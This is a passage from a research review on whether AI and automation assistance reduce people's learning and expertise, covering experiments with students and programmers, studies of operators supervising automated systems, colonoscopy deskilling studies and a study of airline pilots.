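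*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the fraction experiments, the researchers gave the assistant the correct solution to every problem, so its mistakes can't explain the results. In the first of these, 354 adults worked through 12 problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. They could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. People who had had the assistant solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. There was no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

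Part of this gap may exist because the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Someone who was very bad at fractions could solve three with the assistant but not without it. After all the exclusions, 185 of the 191 people with the assistant remained, but only 120 of the 163 in the control group, which had probably lost many of its weakest members.

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and ran the experiment again with 667 people. This time everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded those who solved none. Each group lost about 12 per cent of its members. The gap in unaided scores shrank, with the AI group scoring 71 per cent and the control group 77. The AI group also skipped more problems (10 per cent against 7), but that difference could easily be chance. The better experiment shows a small loss of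 performance and only weak evidence that AI use made people give up more. Part of the loss might reflect annoyance at losing the AI before the final problems. The control group lost a sidebar at the same point, but it only showed solutions they had already seen, so they had less reason to be annoyed.

### Learning to program with an assistant

Most adults learned fractions at school, so the people in Liu's experiments were reviewing more than learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. None of the engineers had used Trio before. All of them had instructions and could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write both programs correctly on request. All the engineers then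 took a quiz without AI.

The engineers who had used AI scored 50 per cent on average, and the others scored 67 per cent. The AI users weren't significantly faster either, because some of them spent a long time writing questions for the assistant. Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, describes the participants as mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. At every level of experience, those without AI did better on average.

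The quiz asked people to explain concepts, read code and find the cause of errors. The gap was widest on errors, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. The typical engineer ran into three errors while programming without AI and one with it. Some were typing mistakes. Others came from misunderstanding Trio, for example by starting an operation without telling the program to wait for it, and the person had to work out how Trio handles such operations before the program would run. Diagnosing an error takes something close to understanding, because a programmer has to know how the parts of the program depend on each other, and the quiz contained errors that the AI users had never had to deal with.

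*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and two co-workers, 2026) describes a similar trial, in which 55 computer science students completed three exercises in C using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. Those with ChatGPT got better marks for their code, 89 per cent against 69. But they scored lower when both groups answered questions about the exercises without help, 41 per cent against 53, and again two days later, 39 against 52. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the difference must have arisen while they were working. However, some questions were about details of the code they had handed in, and the ChatGPT users regarded only 45 per cent of that code as their own. Anyone would remember less about code they hadn't written, so the result is evidence about memory and leaves open how well either group understood C.

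### When AI helped people learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Half the students could use any AI tool, and about 70 per cent of these did, nearly always ChatGPT. Everyone then answered five questions without help. About a week later, in tests they hadn't been told to expect, they answered ten more questions and wrote a second essay, again without help.

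| Unaided test | Without AI | Gain from access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Straight afterwards | 56.3% | 7.2 points (0.28 standard deviations) |
| About a week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) |

Students who had been allowed to use AI also scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on their second essays. These essays come closer to testing understanding than most outcomes in this field. For one question, students had to compare technical, economic and political barriers to carbon capture and argue which mattered most, which would be hard to do well with only recalled facts. The gains after a week are less certain than the first gain, since results at least as large would occur about 7 or 8 per cent of the time if AI made no difference.

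The first gain has a different weakness. Students who were allowed AI during the lesson were more likely to cheat on the test that followed. When Contractor and Reyes left out everyone who admitted to cheating, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody cheated a week later.

Students with AI spent the same total time on the task, but less of it writing and more of it reading and searching for information. They most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. This suggests that ChatGPT did some of the drafting and left them more time for the subject. The researchers point out, however, that the students had little else to do in the laboratory; students at home can use the time saved for something other than studying.

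AI helped these students and hindered the engineers, although both trials gave people about 35 minutes with GPT-4o and material that was new to them. The participants' goals may explain the difference. Shen and Tamkin asked the engineers to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, while Contractor and Reyes told the students that their main task was to learn and rewarded right answers with tickets for a cash lottery. The kind of work AI took over could also explain it. An engineer who leaves the coding to an assistant doesn't encounter the errors through which people learn about Trio, whereas a student can learn a lot about gene editing before writing anything. Nobody has yet varied these factors within a single trial, so both explanations are guesses.

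The Middlebury result is not an outlier. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other randomised studies that had tested people without AI after they had learned with it. On average, AI raised unaided scores by 0.19 standard deviations. Many of these studies tested specially designed tutors, so the average is weak evidence about the chatbots people use every day, but it does count against a general claim that people can't learn while AI is helping them. The biggest gain that Fan reports comes from an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy in their own words while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations.

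AI can also help by showing learners how to solve a problem. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 people worked on mathematics problems. Those who saw help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for those who had no help. One would expect this from Sweller's research on worked examples.

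### Did asking for answers do the harm?

In several of these trials, people who asked AI for explanations learned about as much as people without it, or more, and people who asked it for answers learned least. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the engineers and sorted those who had AI into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
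| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

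The first and fourth groups did almost the same thing, but the two people in the fourth group then asked about the code they had received. Engineers who typed out the assistant's code by hand did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it.

However, the engineers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able, and might have done well anyway. Those who kept asking it to fix their code may have done so because they were already confused. Contractor and Reyes found a similar pattern among their students, but only 9 per cent of the AI users, about six people, used it only to do the work for them.

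An invented example shows how large a gap such choices can produce on their own. Suppose that 100 curious learners would score 80 per cent on a test and 100 hurried ones would score 60, however they used the chatbot. Eighty of the curious learners and 20 of the hurried ones ask it for explanations, and the rest ask for answers. The two averages are then:

- Explanations: (80 × 80 + 20 × 60) ÷ 100 = 76 per cent
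- Answers: (20 × 80 + 80 × 60) ÷ 100 = 64 per cent

The people who asked for explanations are 12 points ahead of those who didn't, even though asking helped no one. Random assignment prevents this kind of misleading gap when researchers compare everyone who had AI with everyone who didn't, but not when they compare people within the AI group, who chose for themselves whether to ask.

The second experiment by Liu and colleagues shows a sign of this problem. Most people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group's 77. But the 37 people who said they hadn't used the assistant at all solved 89 per cent. They had practised in much the same way as the control group, so the assistant is very unlikely to have caused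 their 12-point lead. They were probably keener, or better at fractions in ways the first three easy problems didn't reveal. The people who chose to ask for answers may also have differed from the others to begin with. Liu and colleagues say that these comparisons don't necessarily show cause and effect.

Researchers can get around this by randomly steering people towards one way of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did so, using hints, written guidance, a set sequence of prompts or a requirement to take notes. In four of them, people steered towards doing more of the work scored higher on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four is the Turkish trial, where the tutor also had the advantage of giving correct answers. In a fifth, a tutor designed to support learning did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, by Franco and colleagues,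 written guidance persuaded students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't raise their exam scores, which doesn't fit the simple account that people learn more whenever they hand less of the work to AI.

These experiments are fairly good evidence that the kind of help affects how much people learn, but weaker evidence about why. Fan observes that nobody has randomised how much thinking learners do, so the idea that people learn less because AI does their thinking remains a well-supported guess.

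Asking learners to think more can also backfire. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. Some were told what to change, some got only prompts to reflect on their work, and some got a mixture of the two. The odds that a student revised the work were about three times as high with direct feedback as with prompts alone, and the mixture did best. Fan attributes this to novices often not knowing how to act on a prompt to reflect. The trial doesn't show that direct feedback taught students more, because revising an assignment isn't the same as learning from it.

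### Minutes, weeks and years

Most of these researchers tested people within an hour of taking the AI away, and few tested whether people could apply what they had learned to new kinds of problems. In Liu's experiments, the final problems were the same kind people had practised. Yizhou Fan (not the Fan who separates help from thinking) and colleagues did test for transfer, in a 2025 trial with 117 people. ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned or how well they could apply it elsewhere. The trial found neither the harm the fourth premise predicts nor the benefit enthusiasts hope for. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues added an AI tutor to mathematics exercises that students had to master before moving on. The tutor helped students recover from mistakes, but their gains on a later test were small and mostly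 on material they had already practised.

A few studies lasted longer. In one by Barcaui, which Fan also describes, 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had unrestricted use of a chatbot while studying scored 11 percentage points lower than those who studied in the traditional way. This is the longest delay in any trial that found a loss, and it suggests that at least some of the harm isn't just the shock of losing a tool after half an hour of use.

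The longest randomised trial found a small benefit. *One Click Away* reports on two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where some pupils used the learning website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their remedial mathematics sessions. The researchers set the tutor to coach pupils instead of giving answers. Pupils' scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The pupils used the website's exercises as well as the tutor, so the AI may account for only part of the gain.

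By contrast, PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* reports that Chinese pupils who had used generative AI for two years or more did an estimated 24 per cent worse in the upper secondary entrance exam, or 1.5 standard deviations. That is about twice the loss in Shen and Tamkin's trial. Scores from 2022, before ChatGPT came out, showed no such effect, which suggests that the pupils who took up AI were not weaker to begin with. But pupils can change in other ways over two years. For example, one who loses interest in school may start using AI for homework and also stop revising.

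Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, but looked for a pattern that it might leave, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. This is a rough guide, because good programmers also do that without AI. After ChatGPT came out, users who fitted the pattern more closely improved slightly less, with a shortfall of about 6 per cent of the average gain. Among those who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, there was no clear difference. At one of these contests, recent entrants who had moved further towards the pattern belonged to teams that scored higher. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds let through people who had used AI to support their practice and kept out those who had used it to avoid practising.

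### Getting an answer without an explanation

All these chatbots and tutors could explain their answers, or at least produce something that looked like an explanation. A doctor who reads a cancer risk off a screen gets only a number. The trial closest to the doctor's situation is a puzzle experiment. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) asked 124 adults to put six objects in the one order that satisfied five rules. Everyone first solved some puzzles alone. During the next 20 minutes, two of the three groups could click a button that revealed the correct place of one randomly chosen object, with no explanation. Each click deducted a small part of the point they would earn for solving the puzzle, and one group lost nearly twice as much per click as the other. Finally, everyone worked alone again.

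All three groups got faster. People who couldn't get help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. That order is what one would expect if help gets in the way of learning, but the difference between no help and cheap help is weak evidence, since chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The groups were equally accurate at the end, but people who had had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none. About 40 per cent of those who could get help never asked for it, which may have made the effect look smaller than it was.

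Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. After accounting for this, the number of times they asked made little difference. Here, too, people chose how long to work alone. They could also get faster at the puzzles without reasoning better, by learning to look for markings on some objects that revealed their positions.

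Getting only a prediction could be worse for learning than using a chatbot. Nearly half of the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's study were in the three groups that did well, and everyone in those groups had asked for explanations or asked about concepts. Someone given only a risk score can't ask such questions, and waits far longer for feedback than a programmer, who finds out within seconds whether the code runs. A trainee doctor at work also hasn't been told to learn from the score, and won't be quizzed afterward.

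In another respect, a bare prediction might do less damage. An engineer who has an assistant write code skips work she would otherwise have had to do, but a radiologist who reads a patient's five-year risk from Clairity's program may never have estimated such risks herself. In that case, the score doesn't replace any of her reasoning, though a trainee who would once have worked through the patient's age, genes and family history does lose the practice. To find out how much this matters, researchers could have some trainees estimate each patient's risk and give others only the score. Months later, they could ask both groups how the risk would change if part of the patient's family history turned out to be wrong.

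## Why supervisors of automation lose track of what is happening

Experts can also lose track of what an automated system is doing, even within a single shift. An engineer who has run a chemical plant for twenty years still knows how it works after watching a computer run it all morning, but she may not know its current state. Human factors researchers would say she is out of the loop, meaning that she has lost track of the process because she supervises it without taking part.

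### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in 1983 why this happens. Designers who think of operators as unreliable try to automate their work, but operators always keep some tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. Operators usually also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it can't cope.

To take over from an automated system, an operator needs to know how the plant behaves. Bainbridge argued that people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing what happens, and doubted that operators would understand much of what they learned in a classroom without practical exercises. People also struggle to recall knowledge they seldom use, such as a school subject they haven't thought about since the exam.

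Even an operator who knows the plant well needs a picture of its current state. According to Bainbridge, this picture consists less of readings than of the predictions and decisions the operator has already made from them, and it takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have that time, and she probably faces an unusual fault that calls for more skill than normal operation does. The computer has also taken over the easy work that used to keep her picture up to date.

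An operator who is out of the loop still knows the points and arrows on Grimm's map of dependence but no longer knows the current values. She could explain how temperature affects pressure, but not what would happen if she closed a particular valve now, because that depends on which other valves are open.

Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to watching automated systems. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

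Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a water tank develops a slowly growing leak, an operator who keeps the level steady by hand has to open the inlet valve a little further every few minutes, and soon suspects a leak. When an automatic controller adjusts the valve instead, the operator sees a steady level until the valve is fully open, and by then the leak is large. On a China Airlines flight in 1985, one engine lost power and the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew. When they disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and descended steeply.

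Supervising an automated system is hardest when it makes better decisions than its supervisor. Managers may install such a system because human judgement isn't good enough, and then ask a human to judge whether its decisions are acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. She thought that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, it should use a method and speed they can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. Otherwise, operators who disagree with a decision can't trace the steps that led to it and find where they disagree.

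Her article is mostly argument, and some of the evidence she cited is mixed. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. They reported planning more in emergencies with the aircraft itself, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think.

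### Noticing, comprehending and projecting

The human factors researcher Mica Endsley divides situation awareness, or knowing what is going on, into three levels: noticing, comprehending and projecting. The operator of the leaking tank notices that the inlet valve is further open than it was an hour ago. She comprehends this if she realises that water must be escaping, and she projects if she works out that the valve will soon be fully open and the level will then fall. Researchers often measure these levels by pausing a simulation, blanking the displays and asking people about the situation. Questions about comprehension and projection come close to testing understanding.

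Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, asked people to make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that uses rules to recommend decisions. Some people made every decision themselves, while the system made some or all of the decisions for others. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide alone. People who had received more help were less aware of the situation and took longer to decide, although they hadn't found the work any easier.

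Endsley later explained that only comprehension had suffered. People who used the system noticed the basic facts just as well as people who worked by hand, but they had less idea what those facts meant for their goals. This is unusually direct evidence that automation can reduce understanding, though the evidence concerns the situation at hand, not navigation in general. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a switch from active to passive information processing. That fits Chi's finding that students learned more from a text when they explained it to themselves.

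*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports a different result. In its simulated control task, people were more aware of the situation when the computer made the decisions. People who don't have to decide have more attention to spare for the situation. In later experiments, though, this advantage tended to disappear when people had a second task.

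### Why people stop checking

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in people who monitor automation. Complacency means watching an automated process less closely than one should, usually because it has been reliable. A complacent operator may miss a fault because no alarm went off. Automation bias means following a system's advice instead of looking for other information and weighing it. An operator with this bias may act on a false alarm even though other instruments contradict it.

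In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would respond to such an alert by reducing the engine to idle. They evidently knew what to do but didn't do it. Studies of this kind usually count the errors people fail to catch, so they show that people have stopped checking, but not that they have stopped understanding.

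Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency is most likely when other tasks compete for that attention. Experts are prone to both, and training doesn't easily cure either.

Checking less can be a sensible use of time. Suppose it takes a minute to check one of a system's answers and one answer in 1,000 is wrong. Someone who checks everything then spends nearly 17 hours for each error she finds. If the system improves until only one answer in 10,000 is wrong, she spends about 167 hours per error. She has good reason to stop checking, and that reason gets stronger as the system improves. But if she reasoned about the subject only when she was checking, she also stops reasoning about it, even if every answer she would have checked was right.

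### The lumberjack effect

Some systems leave people much more to do than others. In a hospital, a system might draw attention to a patient's abnormal symptoms, combine the symptoms into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or deliver the drug through a pump. A system that takes over later stages has a higher degree of automation. The degree can also vary within a stage. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* gives the example of an alarm that identifies a particular problem, which is more automated than one that only signals that something is wrong.

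In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Few reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by score, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of +1 would mean that scores always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 that they always fell.

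| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped people while it worked and left them worse off when it failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The effect on situation awareness is less certain, since five experiments found a loss, four found no difference and two found a gain. The researchers also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness, so these results don't measure comprehension alone.

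Performance after a breakdown fell most steeply (a correlation of −0.90) in experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also selected an action. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, and they link this to the generation effect from memory research. But only two of the six experiments that made this comparison tested people after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. In 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, the participants were students.

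### Nuclear operators

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer help. More automation had no detectable effect on how well they handled failures or on their workload, and their situation awareness improved.

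*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes a study in which automation started up a simulated reactor and brought it to half power, while operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers looked for moments when the operators had lost track of what was happening and found 17 probable cases, but closer analysis didn't show the decline in performance they had expected. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting awareness or how people handled failures, but most of the participants were engineers working alone rather than licensed crews. Jamieson and Skraaning think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, which would make it risky to predict what happens in a control room from experiments with students.

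Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the 2020 study couldn't settle the matter. It had only eight crews, so it might have missed a real effect, and it didn't measure routine performance. The failure the crews faced was a plant valve that didn't close, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself. In the test of situation awareness, crews had to identify which of the plant's readings were important, but not what those readings were. Jamieson and Skraaning had also discounted the crews' own ratings, which suggested that they felt further out of the loop when the computer did more.

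Two of these objections matter less if the question is whether automation harms understanding. A stuck valve is a good test of whether operators understand the plant, even if the computer is still working. Knowing which readings are important in a given situation is also closer to comprehension than knowing their values. But the crews answered these questions after each scenario had ended, when they might have had time to work out what had gone wrong. Every scenario also involved a valve stuck open, so after the first one they could guess the fault.

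Wickens and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the effect applies to complex real work, which seems right. Professionals do sometimes lose track. Of the 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Gawron documented in 2019, about 58 per cent involved crews who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. But a list of accidents can't show how often automation helped crews keep track.

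### From control rooms to AI predictions

Some people who use AI are in much the same position as a plant operator. A programmer who leaves an AI agent to rewrite a large program may come back to code she no longer recognises. Drivers of partly automated cars have to supervise a situation that changes every second, but even for them the evidence that automation reduces attention is mixed overall, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). The paper notes that some earlier studies found drivers looking away from the road much more when the system was on.

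Bainbridge's point about the running picture applies less to a doctor who receives a patient's five-year cancer risk than to a nurse on a ward where a program warns that a patient is getting worse. A nurse who relies on the warnings may not have followed how each patient has changed during the night, so when a warning comes, she has to work out from scratch what has happened. The doctor has no fast-moving process to follow, and if the risk figure puzzles her, she can usually spend ten minutes with the patient's file, whereas a pilot may have seconds.

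The kind of automation that most harms understanding may also differ from the kind that most harms people's ability to take over. A cancer risk score analyses information, while a recommendation to have another scan selects an action. Going by the meta-analysis, doctors who get only the score should cope fairly well if the program breaks down, because they still decide what to do. But the score replaces the analysis that would have helped them understand why a patient is at risk.

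AI predictions also tend to fail less visibly. In many of the experiments the automation stopped working, so people knew they had to take over. A program that predicts risk is more likely to keep producing figures, with no sign of which ones are wrong. The research on complacency and automation bias is therefore more relevant to AI predictions than the research on taking over. But experimenters usually make the automation fail at random, so people can't learn when to distrust it. By contrast, a doctor who knew why a model had rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk could focus her checks on similar patients.

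Often she will have no such knowledge, and then she faces the impossible task that Bainbridge described. If Clairity's model responds to changes that a radiologist can't see, she can't tell from the mammogram whether its score is right. A more transparent system might help, but people have to work to use what it shows them. When 24 US Army aviators tried an automated system with more and less transparent displays, the more transparent ones increased their mental workload. That might be good if the extra work went into understanding the system, but a measure of workload can't show whether it did. Bainbridge suspected that operators might learn little about a plant from a display so clear that they could take in the information without thinking.

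## Whether experienced professionals lose what they once knew

If the fourth premise is right, an engineer who leaves a chemical plant to a computer for years may understand the plant itself less well, which is a more lasting loss than being out of the loop for a shift. Losing an ability through lack of use is called deskilling. To demonstrate it, researchers would ideally test people before they start using an automated system, test them again without it much later, and compare them with similar colleagues who never used it. The best-known studies of doctors, pilots and accountants each do only part of this.

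### Three studies of colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyze the same video and mark anything that looks like a growth. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

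*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) started the current debate. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI system on some days but not others. In the three months before that, 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the same doctors found them in 22.4 per cent of colonoscopies on days without AI. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

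However, other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time. The patients were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But they had no record of how long the doctors spent examining the bowel, and Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that this could make a big difference.

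The results from the days with AI also make the fall harder to interpret. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, still lower than before AI arrived, though this difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues think AI may have been making up for some of the skill the doctors had lost. Alternatively, the new patients may have had fewer adenomas or the doctors may have been busier, either of which would lower the detection rate with and without AI.

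Two other studies found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen Norwegian doctors who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Japanese centre that installed AI in half its examination rooms. The researchers followed detection rates in both kinds of room for three years. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

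| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | 53, no novices |
| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443 without AI | 5,013 with and without AI | 4,712 with and without AI |
| When doctors worked without AI | On days between AI days | After they stopped using AI | In rooms without AI |
| Length of study | 6 months | About 3½ years | 3 years |
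| What the researchers counted | Adenomas | Polyps that looked 5 mm or larger | Adenomas |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Inexperienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after | Improved among good detectors, steady among the rest |

The Norwegian and Polish results conflict less than they seem to. Pedersen and colleagues estimated that, after using AI, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, but anything from 0.76 to 1.12 was plausible. With a starting rate of 28.3 per cent, the lower figure means a fall to about 23 per cent:

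- Odds before AI: 0.283 ÷ 0.717 = 0.395
- Odds after AI, at the lower limit: 0.395 × 0.76 = 0.300
- Detection rate after AI: 0.300 ÷ 1.300 = 23 per cent

The study could therefore have missed a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. For the inexperienced doctors, the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. They may have improved with practice during that time, which would hide any harm from AI. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to say much about them.

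The timing of the tests may also matter, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary. A doctor who is used to the AI pointing out growths may search less carefully on a day without it, but start searching properly again once it is gone for good. Osmani likewise doubts that such experienced doctors could lose their skill in three months and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

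The Japanese study lasted much longer, but it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use doesn't deskill doctors, but notes that some of the researchers had helped develop AI systems of this kind. It also says the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, which is wrong, because everyone in that study was experienced.

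Researchers also dispute whether the Japanese patients were comparable. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) note that doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggest that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues report 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. They say the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so AI was unlikely to affect whether doctors saw them, and think the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the study hadn't measured. That is plausible, but it also makes it harder to attribute changes in detection over the three years to the doctors' skill.

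These studies do not settle whether using AI makes doctors worse at finding adenomas. A better trial would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for a year and others to work without it, then test both groups without AI on similar patients.

### Seeing a growth and understanding a disease

Even if the Polish doctors did get worse at finding adenomas, they may have understood bowel cancer as well as ever. Finding an adenoma is mostly a perceptual skill, because it requires noticing a small irregularity in a moving picture. A doctor who has become worse at this may still be able to explain how an adenoma turns into cancer and what would probably happen if she left one in place. A doctor could also keep finding as many growths as before while gradually forgetting why some are more dangerous than others. None of the three studies tested what the doctors could explain or work out.

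Researchers' explanation for the loss is also about perception. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had AI. This suggests that they searched less widely, but it doesn't show that they thought less about the disease.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that if AI reliably spots growths, doctors can pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel, judging which growths matter and deciding what to do next. They call this skill reallocation. Judging growths requires much more understanding than spotting them. They claim the Polish study shows that this shift is already happening, but the study didn't measure what doctors paid attention to. Doctors did find the same number of advanced adenomas as before, about six per 100 colonoscopies, which fits the idea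 but is weak evidence for it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) also separates detecting things in images from open-ended diagnostic reasoning, in which a doctor combines a patient's symptoms, history and test results. Of the nine main studies of doctors and AI that the review assesses, only the Polish study looks at whether doctors keep their skills. None tests whether doctors get worse at diagnostic reasoning after a period of relying on AI. A study that did would come much closer to testing the fourth premise.

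### What airline pilots forgot

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) separately tested the physical skill and the reasoning that flying requires. They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with and without various automated systems. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience, mostly in highly automated planes.

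The pilots' hand flying held up well. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, turned off. Yet when they had to fly that way, most stayed close to their assigned course, height and speed. They had more trouble with speed during the busy minutes after abandoning a landing, but mainly when some of the automation was still on.

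The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, which normally keeps track of the plane's position and directs it to each point on the route. None had been practising this. Only one of the 16 got through the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all still knew how to operate the older radio equipment. The serious errors came when pilots did not check the chart, work out where the plane was or plan what to do next.

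The pilots may still have understood navigation when they made these errors, since people can lose track of something they understand. Another part of the experiment comes closer to testing understanding. The researchers made instruments fail and turned off the warnings that would normally identify the fault, so the pilots had to reason about how the readings should fit together to find out which instrument was wrong.

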